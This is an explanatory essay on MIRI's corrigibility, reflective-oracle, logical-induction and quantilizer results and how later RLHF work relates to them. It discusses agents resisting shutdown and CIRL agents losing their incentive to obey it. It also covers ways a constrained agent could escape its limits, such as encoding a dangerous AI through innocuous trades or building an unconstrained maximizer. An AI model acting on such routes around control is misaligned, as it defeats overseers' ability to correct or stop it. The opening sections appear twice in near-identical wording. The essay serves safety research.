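# How logical induction, reflective oracles, quantilizers and the 2015 corrigibility paper were used in later AI research

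## The four results and four kinds of connection

Quantilizers, logical induction, reflective oracles and corrigibility are four ideas about idealized agents, which are mathematical models of decision-makers that leave out most practical limits, such as computing time. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and their co-authors published them between late 2014 and 2016, before the language models behind today's chatbots existed. Later AI researchers have cited all four, and some claim that the usual way of training a language model already makes it a quantilizer in practice. Such a claim might describe an influence, a coincidence or only a choice of words.

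The oldest of the four results comes from *Corrigibility*, in which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether anyone could build a powerful agent that has no incentive to resist when its programmers try to change it or switch it off. They tried several ways of writing the goals of an agent with a shutdown button, found none that met all their requirements, and left the problem open.

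Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) asked in *Reflective Oracles* how an agent can reason about a world containing other agents that are reasoning about it. If each agent runs the other's program, neither finishes. They proposed using an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Their oracle answers at random where a fixed answer would create a paradox.

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, wrote the quantilizer paper for a workshop at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). She asked what an agent should do when its goal leaves out something its operators care about. She proposed that the agent pick at random from the top few percent of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a human might take, instead of taking the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* announcement described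 the outcome as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

The last of the four results concerns how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treated these probabilities as market prices and required that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk could make unlimited profits from them. They gave an algorithm that meets this requirement, but called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

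Well before anyone could build a smarter-than-human machine, MIRI was trying to work out what it would mean for one to reason well and to pursue the goals its makers intended. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that tests alone could not justify enough confidence in such a system, and that researchers would also need a precise statement of the problem it should solve. The paper listed logical uncertainty and corrigibility among the open problems. To find such problems, MIRI (2015) asked what researchers would still be unable to solve if the task were far simpler, for example with unlimited computing power and a very easy goal. This approach was modeled on computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could in principle play perfectly by searching every line of play. No computer can carry out that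 search, but practical chess programs grew out of the idea. MIRI did not expect anyone to run its idealized algorithms either, but it expected the concepts to be useful whatever design later AI systems had, which can be checked against the subsequent history.

### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

The comparison with language models uses a few terms from machine learning. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text or the whole reply. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a policy so that it earns more reward, a number attached to each action or its result. In a video game, the reward can be the score, which fully captures the goal. For most tasks, nobody can write down what they want as a number, so developers use a proxy reward, something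 measurable that only approximates it. For example, time spent on a page is a proxy for the quality of an article, but a publisher who maximizes it will not necessarily get good articles.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tasks where people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can define one. Developers start with a base policy, a model that has already learned to predict text and has usually had some further training on example answers. People then compare replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use those choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score replies, and they adjust the language model until its replies score well. The score is a proxy that predicts what the raters would choose, which is not quite the same as what is true or useful, and it becomes less reliable for replies unlike any the raters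 saw. If developers optimize too strongly for the score, real quality starts to fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

One common precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π(x) for the probability that the trained policy gives to reply x, and π₀(x) for the probability under the base policy. Then

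D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible replies. The fraction inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the trained policy makes the reply. The divergence is therefore the average log likelihood ratio, with the average taken over the replies that the *trained* policy produces. A KL penalty subtracts some multiple of this number from the reward during training.

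Suppose the base policy gives only two replies, a short one with probability 0.9 and a long one with probability 0.1, and training moves both to 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, for the short reply and 0.5/0.1, which is 5, for the long one. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61, or about 0.51. It would be zero if training had changed nothing. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives about 0.37 instead.

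Now suppose the base policy gives the long reply with probability 0.001, and training raises that to 0.05. The long reply is now fifty times more likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15, less than a third of its value in the earlier case. The trained policy still gives the long reply so rarely that the large ratio has little effect on the average. A quantilizer limits this ratio for every action, so keeping the KL divergence small is not obviously the same as quantilizing.

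### Four ways to be connected

A later piece of work can be related to one of the MIRI results in at least four ways.

- In a *technical use*, the later work relies on the earlier definition or theorem and would fail or change without it.
- In a *passing citation*, the later work names the earlier one as motivation or background and does not build on it.
- A method has an *independent origin* when it resembles the earlier result but reached its users by another documented line of work.
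- *Relabeling* happens when someone describes an existing method in the vocabulary of an earlier theory that did not produce it.

The categories can overlap. A method can originate independently of the theory, and a later writer can then relabel it in the theory's terms. Relabeling isn't necessarily a mistake, because the new description may be mathematically correct and may teach people something about the method. But it isn't evidence that the theory helped anyone invent the method.

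Nayebi (2026), a paper for a machine ethics workshop, is a fairly clear case of technical use. Its Definition 1 restates the five requirements from the 2015 corrigibility paper, with credit to Soares and colleagues. Without that definition, the paper would need another account of its central term. Nayebi took a definition from the earlier paper, not a theorem, which shows that a paper can depend heavily on how an earlier one set up a problem without using any of its proofs.

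### Telling them apart

Dates are the easiest evidence to check, and they mostly rule out connections. A method in use before 2016 cannot have come from the published theory of quantilizers. The date that matters is when people could first read the work, which is often earlier than the official date. Soares and colleagues presented their corrigibility paper in January 2015, but MIRI had announced it the previous October in *New paper* (2014) and named it in December as one of six papers supporting its research agenda, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

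A citation shows that a paper's authors knew of a work, or at least of its title, but it is much weaker evidence that the work influenced them. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 researchers about 17,154 references in their own papers. The respondents rated about 54% of the references as having had minor or very minor influence on their research choices. The lowest point on the scale read "paper would've been very similar without this reference". In the team's statistical model, the chance that a reference had a major influence was 6.2% if it had one citation and 20.6% if it had 10,000. The four MIRI papers are specialist works, far closer to the lower end of that range, so a sensible starting guess is that any one citation to them reflects little influence. This guess is tentative because the survey covered journals across all the sciences,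 not the preprints and forum posts where much of alignment research appears.

Other counts support the same conclusion, but their numbers differ because they define influence differently. *All Fingers are not Equal* (2016) surveyed the writers of a few selected papers and concluded that about 16% of references were highly influential. It also cited a 1975 study by Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan that judged 40% of references perfunctory. People also cite to show which tradition they belong to, in the hope of being cited in return (*What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, 2019), or to honor pioneers (*Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications*, 2017). In a field as small as AI alignment was in the 2010s, people could plausibly have cited MIRI for any of these reasons.

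To find out what a citation is for, one has to read the sentence around it. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) sorted 1,969 citations in language-processing papers by function, and separately by whether each was essential to the paper's contribution or only positioned it among other work. The two judgments were closely linked at the extremes. Annotators marked as essential 98% of citations that used a source's data or methods and 95% of those that extended them, but no background citations. More than half of the sample was background, even though the researchers had searched for extra examples of some rarer kinds.

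Citations that give a motivation are harder to classify. Jurgens and colleagues' annotators judged 93% of them to be positioning, and by the definitions above they are passing citations. But the scheme in *SemanticCite* (2025) reserves the motivation label for work that directly inspired the research problem. A researcher can get a question from MIRI and answer it with someone else's mathematics. "Passing" understates that connection, which the later paper's equations won't show.

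The citing sentence alone can also mislead. Jurgens and colleagues describe a paper that mentions ImageNet, a large image database, in a sentence that looks like background, but the sentence before it shows that the paper's own dataset was built on top of ImageNet. A citing sentence can also suggest a closer connection than it establishes. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studied cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a model in which a machine learns what a human wants by interacting with that person, and showed that programming errors can remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey wrote that these difficulties "parallel" the ones Soares and colleagues had discussed, but a resemblance does not show whether Carey started from the 2015 paper or noticed the similarity afterwards. Settling that requires reading the body of the argument.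 Software is not a reliable substitute for this reading. Jurgens and colleagues' own classifier was much better than its predecessors, but it reached an F1 score of only 0.59 out of 1 on citation function.

Perhaps the most useful way to tell whether later work made technical use of an earlier result is to imagine removing that result. The use was technical if a proof would then have a gap or an experiment would no longer have a definition of what it measures, but not if the later work would lose only a sentence in its introduction.

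## The four results and four kinds of connection

Quantilizers, logical induction, reflective oracles and corrigibility are four ideas about idealized agents, which are mathematical models of a decision-maker that leave out most practical limits, such as computing time. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and their co-authors published them between late 2014 and 2016, before the language models behind today's chatbots existed. Later AI researchers have cited all four, and some also claim that the usual way of training a language model already makes it a quantilizer in practice. Such a claim might describe the influence of the earlier work, a coincidence or only a choice of words.

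In *Corrigibility*, the oldest of the four results, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether anyone could build a powerful agent with no incentive to resist when its programmers try to change it or switch it off. They tried several ways of writing the goals of an agent with a shutdown button, found none that met all their requirements, and left the problem open.

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) asked how agents can reason about a world that contains other agents reasoning about them. If two agents simply run each other's programs, neither ever finishes. They proposed using an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Their oracle answers at random where a fixed answer would create a paradox.

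Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, wrote the quantilizer paper for a workshop at the 2016 AAAI conference. She asked what an agent should do when its goal leaves out something its operators care about. She proposed that it choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, rather than take the highest-scoring action. In its announcement of the paper, MIRI described the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

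In the last of the four, *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They treated the probabilities as market prices and required that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk could make unlimited profits from them. They also gave an algorithm that meets this requirement, but called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

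MIRI wanted to work out, well before anyone could build a smarter-than-human machine, what it would mean for one to reason well and to pursue the goals its makers intended. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that tests alone could not justify enough confidence in such a system, and that researchers would also need a precise statement of the problem it should solve. They listed logical uncertainty and corrigibility among the open problems. To find problems of this sort, MIRI (2015) asked what researchers would still be unable to solve if the task were far simpler, say with unlimited computing power and a very easy goal. Its precedent was Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how a program could in principle play perfect chess by searching every line of play. No computer can carry out that search, but practical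 chess programs grew out of the idea. MIRI likewise did not expect anyone to run its idealized algorithms, but it expected the concepts to be useful whatever design later AI systems had. That expectation can be checked against the later history.

### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text or the whole reply. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a policy so that it earns more reward, which is a number assigned to each action or its result. In a video game, the reward can be the score. For most tasks, nobody can write down what they want as a number, so developers use a proxy reward, something measurable that only approximates it. For example, time spent on a page is a proxy for an article's quality, but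 maximizing it will not necessarily produce good articles.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tasks where people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can define one. Developers start with a base policy, a model that has learned to predict text and has usually had some further training on example answers. People then compare replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers use those choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score replies, and they adjust the language model until its replies score well. The score is a proxy because it predicts what the raters would choose, which is not quite the same as what is true or useful, and it becomes less reliable for replies unlike any the raters saw. If developers push the score too far, real quality starts to fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

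One common precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π(x) for the probability that the trained policy gives to reply x, and π₀(x) for the probability under the base policy. Then

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible replies. The fraction inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the trained policy makes the reply. The divergence is therefore the average log likelihood ratio, with the average taken over the replies that the *trained* policy produces. A KL penalty subtracts some multiple of this number from the reward during training.

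Suppose the base policy gives only two replies, a short one with probability 0.9 and a long one with probability 0.1, and training moves both to 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, for the short reply and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for the long one. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61, or about 0.51. If training had changed nothing, the divergence would be zero. Swapping the two policies changes the divergence to about 0.37.

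If the base policy gives the long reply with probability only 0.001 and training raises that to 0.05, the long reply becomes fifty times more likely. But the KL divergence is only about 0.15, less than a third of its value in the earlier case, because the trained policy still gives the long reply so rarely that its large ratio adds little to the average. A quantilizer limits the ratio for every action, so keeping the KL divergence small is not obviously the same as quantilizing.

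### Four ways to be connected

A later piece of work can be related to one of the MIRI results in at least four ways.

- In a *technical use*, the later work relies on the earlier definition or theorem and would fail or change without it.
- In a *passing citation*, the later work names the earlier one as motivation or background and does not build on it.
- A method has an *independent origin* when it resembles the earlier result but reached its users by another documented line of work.
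- *Relabeling* happens when someone describes an existing method in the vocabulary of an earlier theory that did not produce it.

The categories can overlap, because a method can have an independent origin and a later writer can still relabel it. The new description may be mathematically correct, and may even teach people something about the method, but it isn't evidence that the theory helped anyone invent it.

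Nayebi (2026), written for a workshop on machine ethics, is a fairly clear case of technical use. It restates the five requirements from the 2015 corrigibility paper as Definition 1 and credits Soares and colleagues for them. Without that definition, the paper would need another account of its central term. Nayebi borrows a definition rather than a theorem, which shows that a researcher can rely heavily on how an earlier paper set up a problem without using any of its proofs.

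### Telling them apart

Dates are the easiest evidence to check, and they mostly help rule out influence. A method in use before anyone had written about quantilizers cannot have come from them. The relevant date is when people could first read the work, which is often earlier than the official date. Soares and colleagues' corrigibility paper belongs to a January 2015 workshop, but MIRI announced it in October 2014 in *New paper* (2014) and listed it that December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) as one of six papers supporting the agenda.

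A citation in a reference list shows that the citing researchers knew of a work, or at least of its title, but it is much weaker evidence of influence. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 researchers about 17,154 references in their own papers, and the respondents rated about 54% of them as having had minor or very minor influence on their research choices. In the team's statistical model, the chance that a reference had a major influence was 6.2% if it had one citation and 20.6% if it had 10,000. The four MIRI papers are specialist works with far fewer than 10,000 citations, so a sensible starting guess is that the paper cited in any one case did not have much influence. This guess is tentative because the survey covered papers in the Web of Science database, not the preprints and forum posts where much alignment research appears.

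Other counts point the same way, though their numbers differ because they define influence differently. *All Fingers are not Equal* (2016) asked researchers about a few selected papers they had written and concluded that about 16% of references were highly influential. It also cited a 1975 study by Moravcsik and Murugesan that judged 40% of references perfunctory. People also cite to show which tradition they belong to, in the hope of being cited in return (*What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, 2019), or to pay homage to pioneers (*Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications*, 2017). In a field as small as AI alignment was in the 2010s, researchers could plausibly have cited MIRI for any of these reasons.

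A reader has to see the sentence around a citation to know what the citation is for. In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016) sorted 1,969 citations in language-processing papers by function, and separately by whether each was essential to the paper's contribution or only positioned it among other work. For some functions, the two judgments matched closely. Annotators marked as essential 98% of citations that used a source's data or methods, 95% of those that extended them, and none of the background citations. More than half of the sample was background, even though the team had searched for extra examples of some rarer kinds.

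Citations that give a motivation are harder to classify. Jurgens and colleagues' annotators judged 93% of them to be positioning, which makes them passing citations by the definitions above. But *SemanticCite* (2025) reserves the motivation label for work that directly inspired the research problem or direction. A researcher can get a question from MIRI and answer it with someone else's mathematics. "Passing" understates this connection, which won't appear in the later paper's equations.

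A citing sentence can also mislead when read alone. Jurgens and colleagues describe a paper that mentions ImageNet, a large image database, in a sentence that looks like pure background, but the previous sentence reveals that the paper's own dataset was built on ImageNet. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a model in which a machine learns what a human wants by interacting with that person. It shows that programming errors can remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey wrote that these difficulties "parallel" the ones Soares and colleagues had discussed, which does not settle whether Carey started from the 2015 paper or noticed the similarity afterwards. Classifying citations with software is also unreliable. Jurgens and colleagues' classifier, though much better than its predecessors, reached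 an F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy) of only 0.59 out of 1 on citation function.

The most useful test is to imagine the later work without the earlier result. The later work made technical use of the result if a proof would have a gap or an experiment would lack a definition of what it measures, but not if the only loss would be a sentence in the introduction. Teplitskiy and colleagues asked their respondents much the same question, with "paper would've been very similar without this reference" as the lowest option. An outsider can apply this test to the mathematics but can't use it to tell what first prompted the research.

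Judging influence requires asking whether the later authors could have known the earlier work, and when they met it. Teplitskiy and colleagues' respondents had found about 58% of their references before their project began or in its early stages, and the later they found a reference, the less it tended to influence them. Shared authorship is about the best evidence of early acquaintance. Paul Christiano co-wrote the reflective-oracles paper and also, in 2017, an early paper on RLHF for deep learning, so he knew some of MIRI's work firsthand. He could have drawn on that work, but this does not show that RLHF draws on reflective oracles, with which it has almost no mathematics in common.

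Resemblance alone is even weaker evidence of influence. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that several people independently making the same discovery is the normal course of science, and that lone discoveries are the exceptions that need explaining. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at calculus, and Darwin and Wallace at natural selection. Merton added that many earlier writers had reached his conclusion, often unaware of each other. Improving a score while staying close to a trusted starting point is a natural enough idea that several groups could have had it independently.

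But Merton also noted that a paper can be influential without being cited, because people stop citing an idea's source once the idea becomes common knowledge. He called this "obliteration by incorporation". *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023) tries to measure this effect by using machine learning to find places where physicists and others name a discovery without citing the paper behind it. Searching for the name works well enough for "quantilizer" or "logical inductor", since neither term has an ordinary meaning and anyone who writes it has come across the idea somewhere. It works less well for "corrigibility", which is an old English word, and it fails completely when someone restates an idea in plain language.

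Asking authors what influenced them helps, but their answers are not fully reliable. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) counted a reference as influential if the citing authors said it was, but acknowledged that authors can be wrong, because a paper may have shaped their thinking without their noticing, or they may not want to admit it. The influence of conversations is even harder to trace. A missing citation therefore does not prove that there was no influence, and concluding that a method arose independently requires evidence of where else it came from. If a later method has neither a traceable link to MIRI nor a documented origin elsewhere, its origin remains an open question.

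## What a quantilizer guarantees

A quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions, a proxy reward that scores them, and a number q between 0 and 1. In Taylor's definition, it ranks the actions by expected proxy reward, collects them from the best down until their combined probability under the base distribution reaches q, and picks one of those collected at random in proportion to its base probability. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore picks at random from the top 10% of actions, measured by base probability rather than by number. A thousand bizarre actions that a human would almost never take may make up only a tiny part of that 10%.

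The base distribution assigns action a probability π₀(a), and the quantilizer assigns it probability π(a). Actions wholly inside the top q fraction have π(a) = π₀(a)/q, and actions wholly below it have π(a) = 0. The action on the boundary gets the remaining probability, which is at most π₀(a)/q.

For example, four actions, listed from worst to best, might have base probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives the best two actions probability 0.5 each and the other two zero. The best action becomes 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, a factor of exactly 1/q, and the second best becomes about 3.3 times as likely. With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it ends up always choosing the highest-scoring action with nonzero base probability.

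### The bound on hidden costs

The safety guarantee follows from the cap on the likelihood ratio. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does and that the proxy reward leaves out. It can be anything, provided it is never negative. Since π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q for every action, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a)·c(a)

A q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling an action from the base distribution. The limit is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

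The bound holds even if nobody knows c. It also holds when the proxy reward is useless or perverse, because the derivation doesn't use the proxy. The only substantive condition is that c is never negative. The argument would fail if c were negative for some action, meaning the action is actually better than its score, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

Taylor proved that no strategy can earn more proxy reward than a quantilizer with the same guaranteed limit on expected cost, if the designers know nothing about the cost except its average under the base distribution. First, a strategy that keeps expected cost within 1/q times the base distribution's, for every possible cost, cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. If it did, a cost that fell entirely on that action would break the limit. Second, a quantilizer earns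 the most proxy reward possible under this cap on probabilities, because it gives the action with the highest proxy reward as much probability as the cap allows, then the second highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

If designers know only the proxy's average error, cutting off the highest-scoring actions gives up proxy reward without improving the worst case. If they also know, for example, that the errors grow quickly toward the top of the ranking, they might do better to cut off those actions as well as the low-scoring ones.

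### One decision and ten thousand

Suppose people doing some job cause a disaster once in every million actions, and a 0.01-quantilizer takes over with their behavior as its base distribution. Its chance of disaster per action is at most 100 times theirs, or one in 10,000. It reaches that figure only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. If disasters are spread evenly through the ranking, the chance stays at one in a million. A maximizer has no such limit, because it always takes the highest-scoring action, even if that action is a disaster.

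A one-in-10,000 chance of disaster may be tolerable for a single decision. Over 10,000 independent decisions at that rate, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, compared with about 1% for the people. Taylor's bound still holds, since the expected number of disasters is 100 times theirs (one, against 0.01), but it is no longer reassuring.

That calculation assumes that each disaster comes from a single action. The bound can fail when harm depends on a combination of separately quantilized actions. For example, a player names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two rounds and earns the sum, with a uniform base distribution and q = 1/8. Quantilizing each round separately produces two numbers above 0.875, while quantilizing the pair produces two numbers that sum to at least 1.5. If a disaster happens exactly when both numbers exceed 0.875, its probability is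 1/64 under the base distribution. Quantilizing the pair raises that to 1/8, which is within the bound, but quantilizing each round separately makes the disaster certain. In general, n separately quantilized decisions can make a particular sequence (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under the base distribution, which is 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ times for q = 0.01 and n = 10,000.

A more far-fetched example shows that a policy can keep to a cap at every step and still lead to serious harm. A trading program buys or sells one share each minute, and its base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. The trading program could choose its trades so that the record is the code of a dangerous AI. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the coin toss, yet the whole sequence would be 2^1,000,000 times as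 likely. Quantilizing each trade separately would be very unlikely to produce this sequence, but the example rules out any general argument that a safe ratio at each step makes the whole run safe.

Treating the whole run as one decision restores the 1/q bound but greatly reduces performance. If the proxy scores of single actions follow a bell curve, a 0.01-quantilizer that acts separately each time scores an average of about 2.7 standard deviations above the base mean per decision. One that picks from the best 1% of complete 10,000-step sequences gains only about 0.027 standard deviations per decision, because high and low scores mostly cancel over a long sequence. The restored bound also doesn't help with the disasters above, since multiplying the people's own 1% chance over the whole run by 100 gives a bound of about 100%.

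There is an intermediate option if the harm adds up over time, for instance as an unknown penalty attached to each state the agent visits. The policy with the best guarantee then maximizes its expected reward minus a multiple of the largest ratio, across states, of how often it visits a state to how often the base policy does. If the set of states is finite and the designers know how actions lead from one state to another, an algorithm can find this policy in polynomial time. But harm does not add up this way in the trading example.

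### When the hidden part can be good

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops the assumption that surprises are always bad. In its model, an action's true performance is its proxy reward plus a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. The designers know only that the hidden reward averages at least −k under the base distribution, which comes from human demonstrations. The reasoning is that a teacher may forget to write down part of the task but still show it when demonstrating it. The best strategy then depends on how high and how low the hidden reward can go.

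In the first case it has a ceiling, b. Taylor's argument still works after a small change, because b minus the hidden reward is never negative and so counts as a cost. Its average under the base distribution is at most b + k, and so its average under the quantilizer is at most (b + k)/q. Rearranging, the quantilizer's hidden reward averages at least

−k/q − b(1 − q)/q

When b is zero, so that the hidden part never helps, this equals −k/q and the result reduces to Taylor's. If a strategy uses only actions that have positive probability under the base distribution, some possible hidden reward makes it do no better than a suitable quantilizer is guaranteed to do. A strategy that uses any other action has no guarantee.

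The second case reverses the limit: the hidden reward can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −b. Always taking the top-scoring action guarantees that score minus b, and copying the demonstrations guarantees their average proxy reward minus k. Quantilizing can't guarantee more than the better of these two, because it may discard low-scoring actions whose hidden reward was very high. If proxy scores average 10 under the demonstrations and reach 100 at best, with k = 5 and b = 50, optimizing guarantees 50 and imitation guarantees 5. If b is 1,000 instead, optimizing guarantees only −900, so imitation has the better guarantee. The theorem as Carey printed it puts every strategy below both figures, which cannot be right, since copying the demonstrations guarantees the second figure. The proof only establishes that no strategy beats the larger one.

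If losses and gains are both unbounded, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other strategy, including every quantilizer with q below 1, makes some action more likely than it is in the demonstrations and another less likely. An adversary can then put an enormous loss on the first action and an enormous gain on the second, balanced so that the demonstrations look fine on average.

Carey also pointed out that adding an imitation bonus to the proxy reward can leave the possible loss unlimited. This happens when the method settles on one action from a continuous range, because that action has a base probability of zero. A KL penalty avoids this problem because it keeps probability spread over many actions.

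Carey's companion post, *When to use quantilization*, was fairly pessimistic about the most ambitious uses. A fully general autonomous agent can do astronomical good or harm, so neither limit holds and only imitation is safe in theory. For narrower tasks, the post left open whether quantilization is suitable and listed the conditions it would need to meet. Doing somewhat better than a human would have to be enough, and the proxy would have to reward departures from imitation enough to justify the risk. The humans would also have to express everything important in either the proxy or their demonstrations, and the AI would have to avoid crowding out rare, unseen benefits.

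The point about unseen benefits corresponds to a weakness that Taylor had already identified. MIRI's announcement of the quantilizer paper warned that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This may well be true of everyday choices, because small events can have large consequences later. The good and harm from a human's choices might roughly cancel out, but a quantilizer could increase the harm by a factor of up to 1/q without increasing the good to match.

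### Choosing q

Even in Carey's first case, someone has to choose q. Lowering it raises both the average proxy reward and the possible hidden loss, k/q. The numbers below assume that proxy scores under the base distribution are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that the hidden part never helps, and that k is 0.01.

| q | Average proxy reward | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed true performance |
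|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.025 | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The best q is close to 0.025. As q falls below that, the proxy reward rises slowly while the possible loss grows in proportion to 1/q. The best q can be very different for other distributions. *When to use quantilization* notes that imitation is best if the proxy is nearly flat, since departing from the base distribution adds risk for almost no gain. Quantilizing is worthwhile when some fairly common actions score much better than average.

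The value of k is a guess. If the true value is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the 0.025-quantilizer guarantees only 2.34 − 4, or −1.66, which is worse than imitation. A designer could not detect the mistake from the quantilizer's scores, because the hidden loss is by definition what the proxy leaves out. As the designer lowers q, measured performance will improve at every step, possibly until a sudden failure. If every action that scores well does so by doing harm, no value of q helps much, and the fault lies with the proxy.

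### Where a safe base distribution comes from

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it is worthless if actions drawn from that distribution often cause disasters. Human behavior is the usual suggestion for the base distribution, but a very good model of one person in one situation might predict a single action with near certainty, which leaves almost nothing to quantilize over. A possible answer is to use a distribution over the plans that might have occurred to the person, since people could easily have made many other plans and often failed to only because they didn't think of them. This distribution would be wider, and it would also include actions that nobody has tried.

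The safety of a base distribution is also hard to verify. To measure a one-in-a-million disaster rate directly, someone would have to watch millions of actions, some of them disastrous. Records of past human work reduce this problem, but only for jobs people already do.

The tradeoff between safety and ability is perhaps the more serious problem. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers using a generative model of good human behavior as the base distribution. A single sample from it is very unlikely to take over the world, and just as unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution. Sampling many times and keeping the best output makes the system both more powerful and more dangerous.

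Suppose an action drawn from the base distribution succeeds at a hard task with probability s and causes a disaster with probability d, and the proxy ranks the successful actions highest. Setting q equal to s then makes the quantilizer succeed every time, with at most a d/s chance of disaster. If s and d are both one in a million, the bound is 1 and gives no protection. If disasters are a million times rarer than successes, the bound is one in a million. A quantilizer is therefore useful for hard tasks only when the base distribution is far more likely to achieve the goal than to cause a disaster. It is hard to see how anyone would establish that for curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI. Finding a one-in-a-million action by sampling also takes about a million tries, each of which must be scored. For much smaller q, the system would have to search for good actions in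 some other way, and there seems to be no general, efficient method that keeps the guarantee.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

Some readers have dismissed quantilizers altogether, arguing that a q-quantilizer is in practice a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits, or about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. They argue for this equivalence in both directions, taking the base distribution to be random strategies weighted toward those with short descriptions.

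A random strategy does at least as well as the best strategy that fits in n bits with a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. Everything in the top 2⁻ⁿ of strategies therefore scores at least as well, and a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ equals or beats an optimizer limited to n bits. Conversely, in a long pseudo-random list of strategies, one of the first 2ⁿ or so is probably in the top 2⁻ⁿ. Specifying its position takes about n bits, so the optimizer can do as well as the quantilizer. Both directions hold only up to a constant number of extra bits. People at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea. According to the objection, if quantilizing amounts to the same thing, it fails too.

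A quantilizer's safety and capability depend on its base distribution. Almost every random set of motor commands would leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so with random commands as the base, q would have to be extremely small for the robot to make coffee. But if people steering the robot by joystick make coffee about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer over a good model of their behavior should do better than they do. This quantilizer can also be described as a superintelligence that can send only two bits, which pick the random seed for an imitator of humans. That seems a good deal safer than a superintelligence that can send any two bits to any machine. However, the quantilizer and the seed-picking superintelligence may work differently inside, and a system that searches hard for the best seed might be more likely to find a way around its limits.

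The equivalence is mathematically sound, but it compares proxy scores and leaves out hidden costs. It is also consistent with Taylor's bound. If a catastrophe has a short description, random strategies cause it fairly often, so their expected cost is high, and the bound, which is 1/q times that cost, is high too. I therefore think the objection is a good argument against a particular base distribution but a weak one against quantilizing.

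### Building something that does not quantilize

The definition of a quantilizer also gives it no reason to remain one when it improves its own code, or to make any other agent it builds a quantilizer. This is an old worry about satisficing, the strategy of settling for any result above some threshold, because one effective way to pass a threshold is to build a maximizer.

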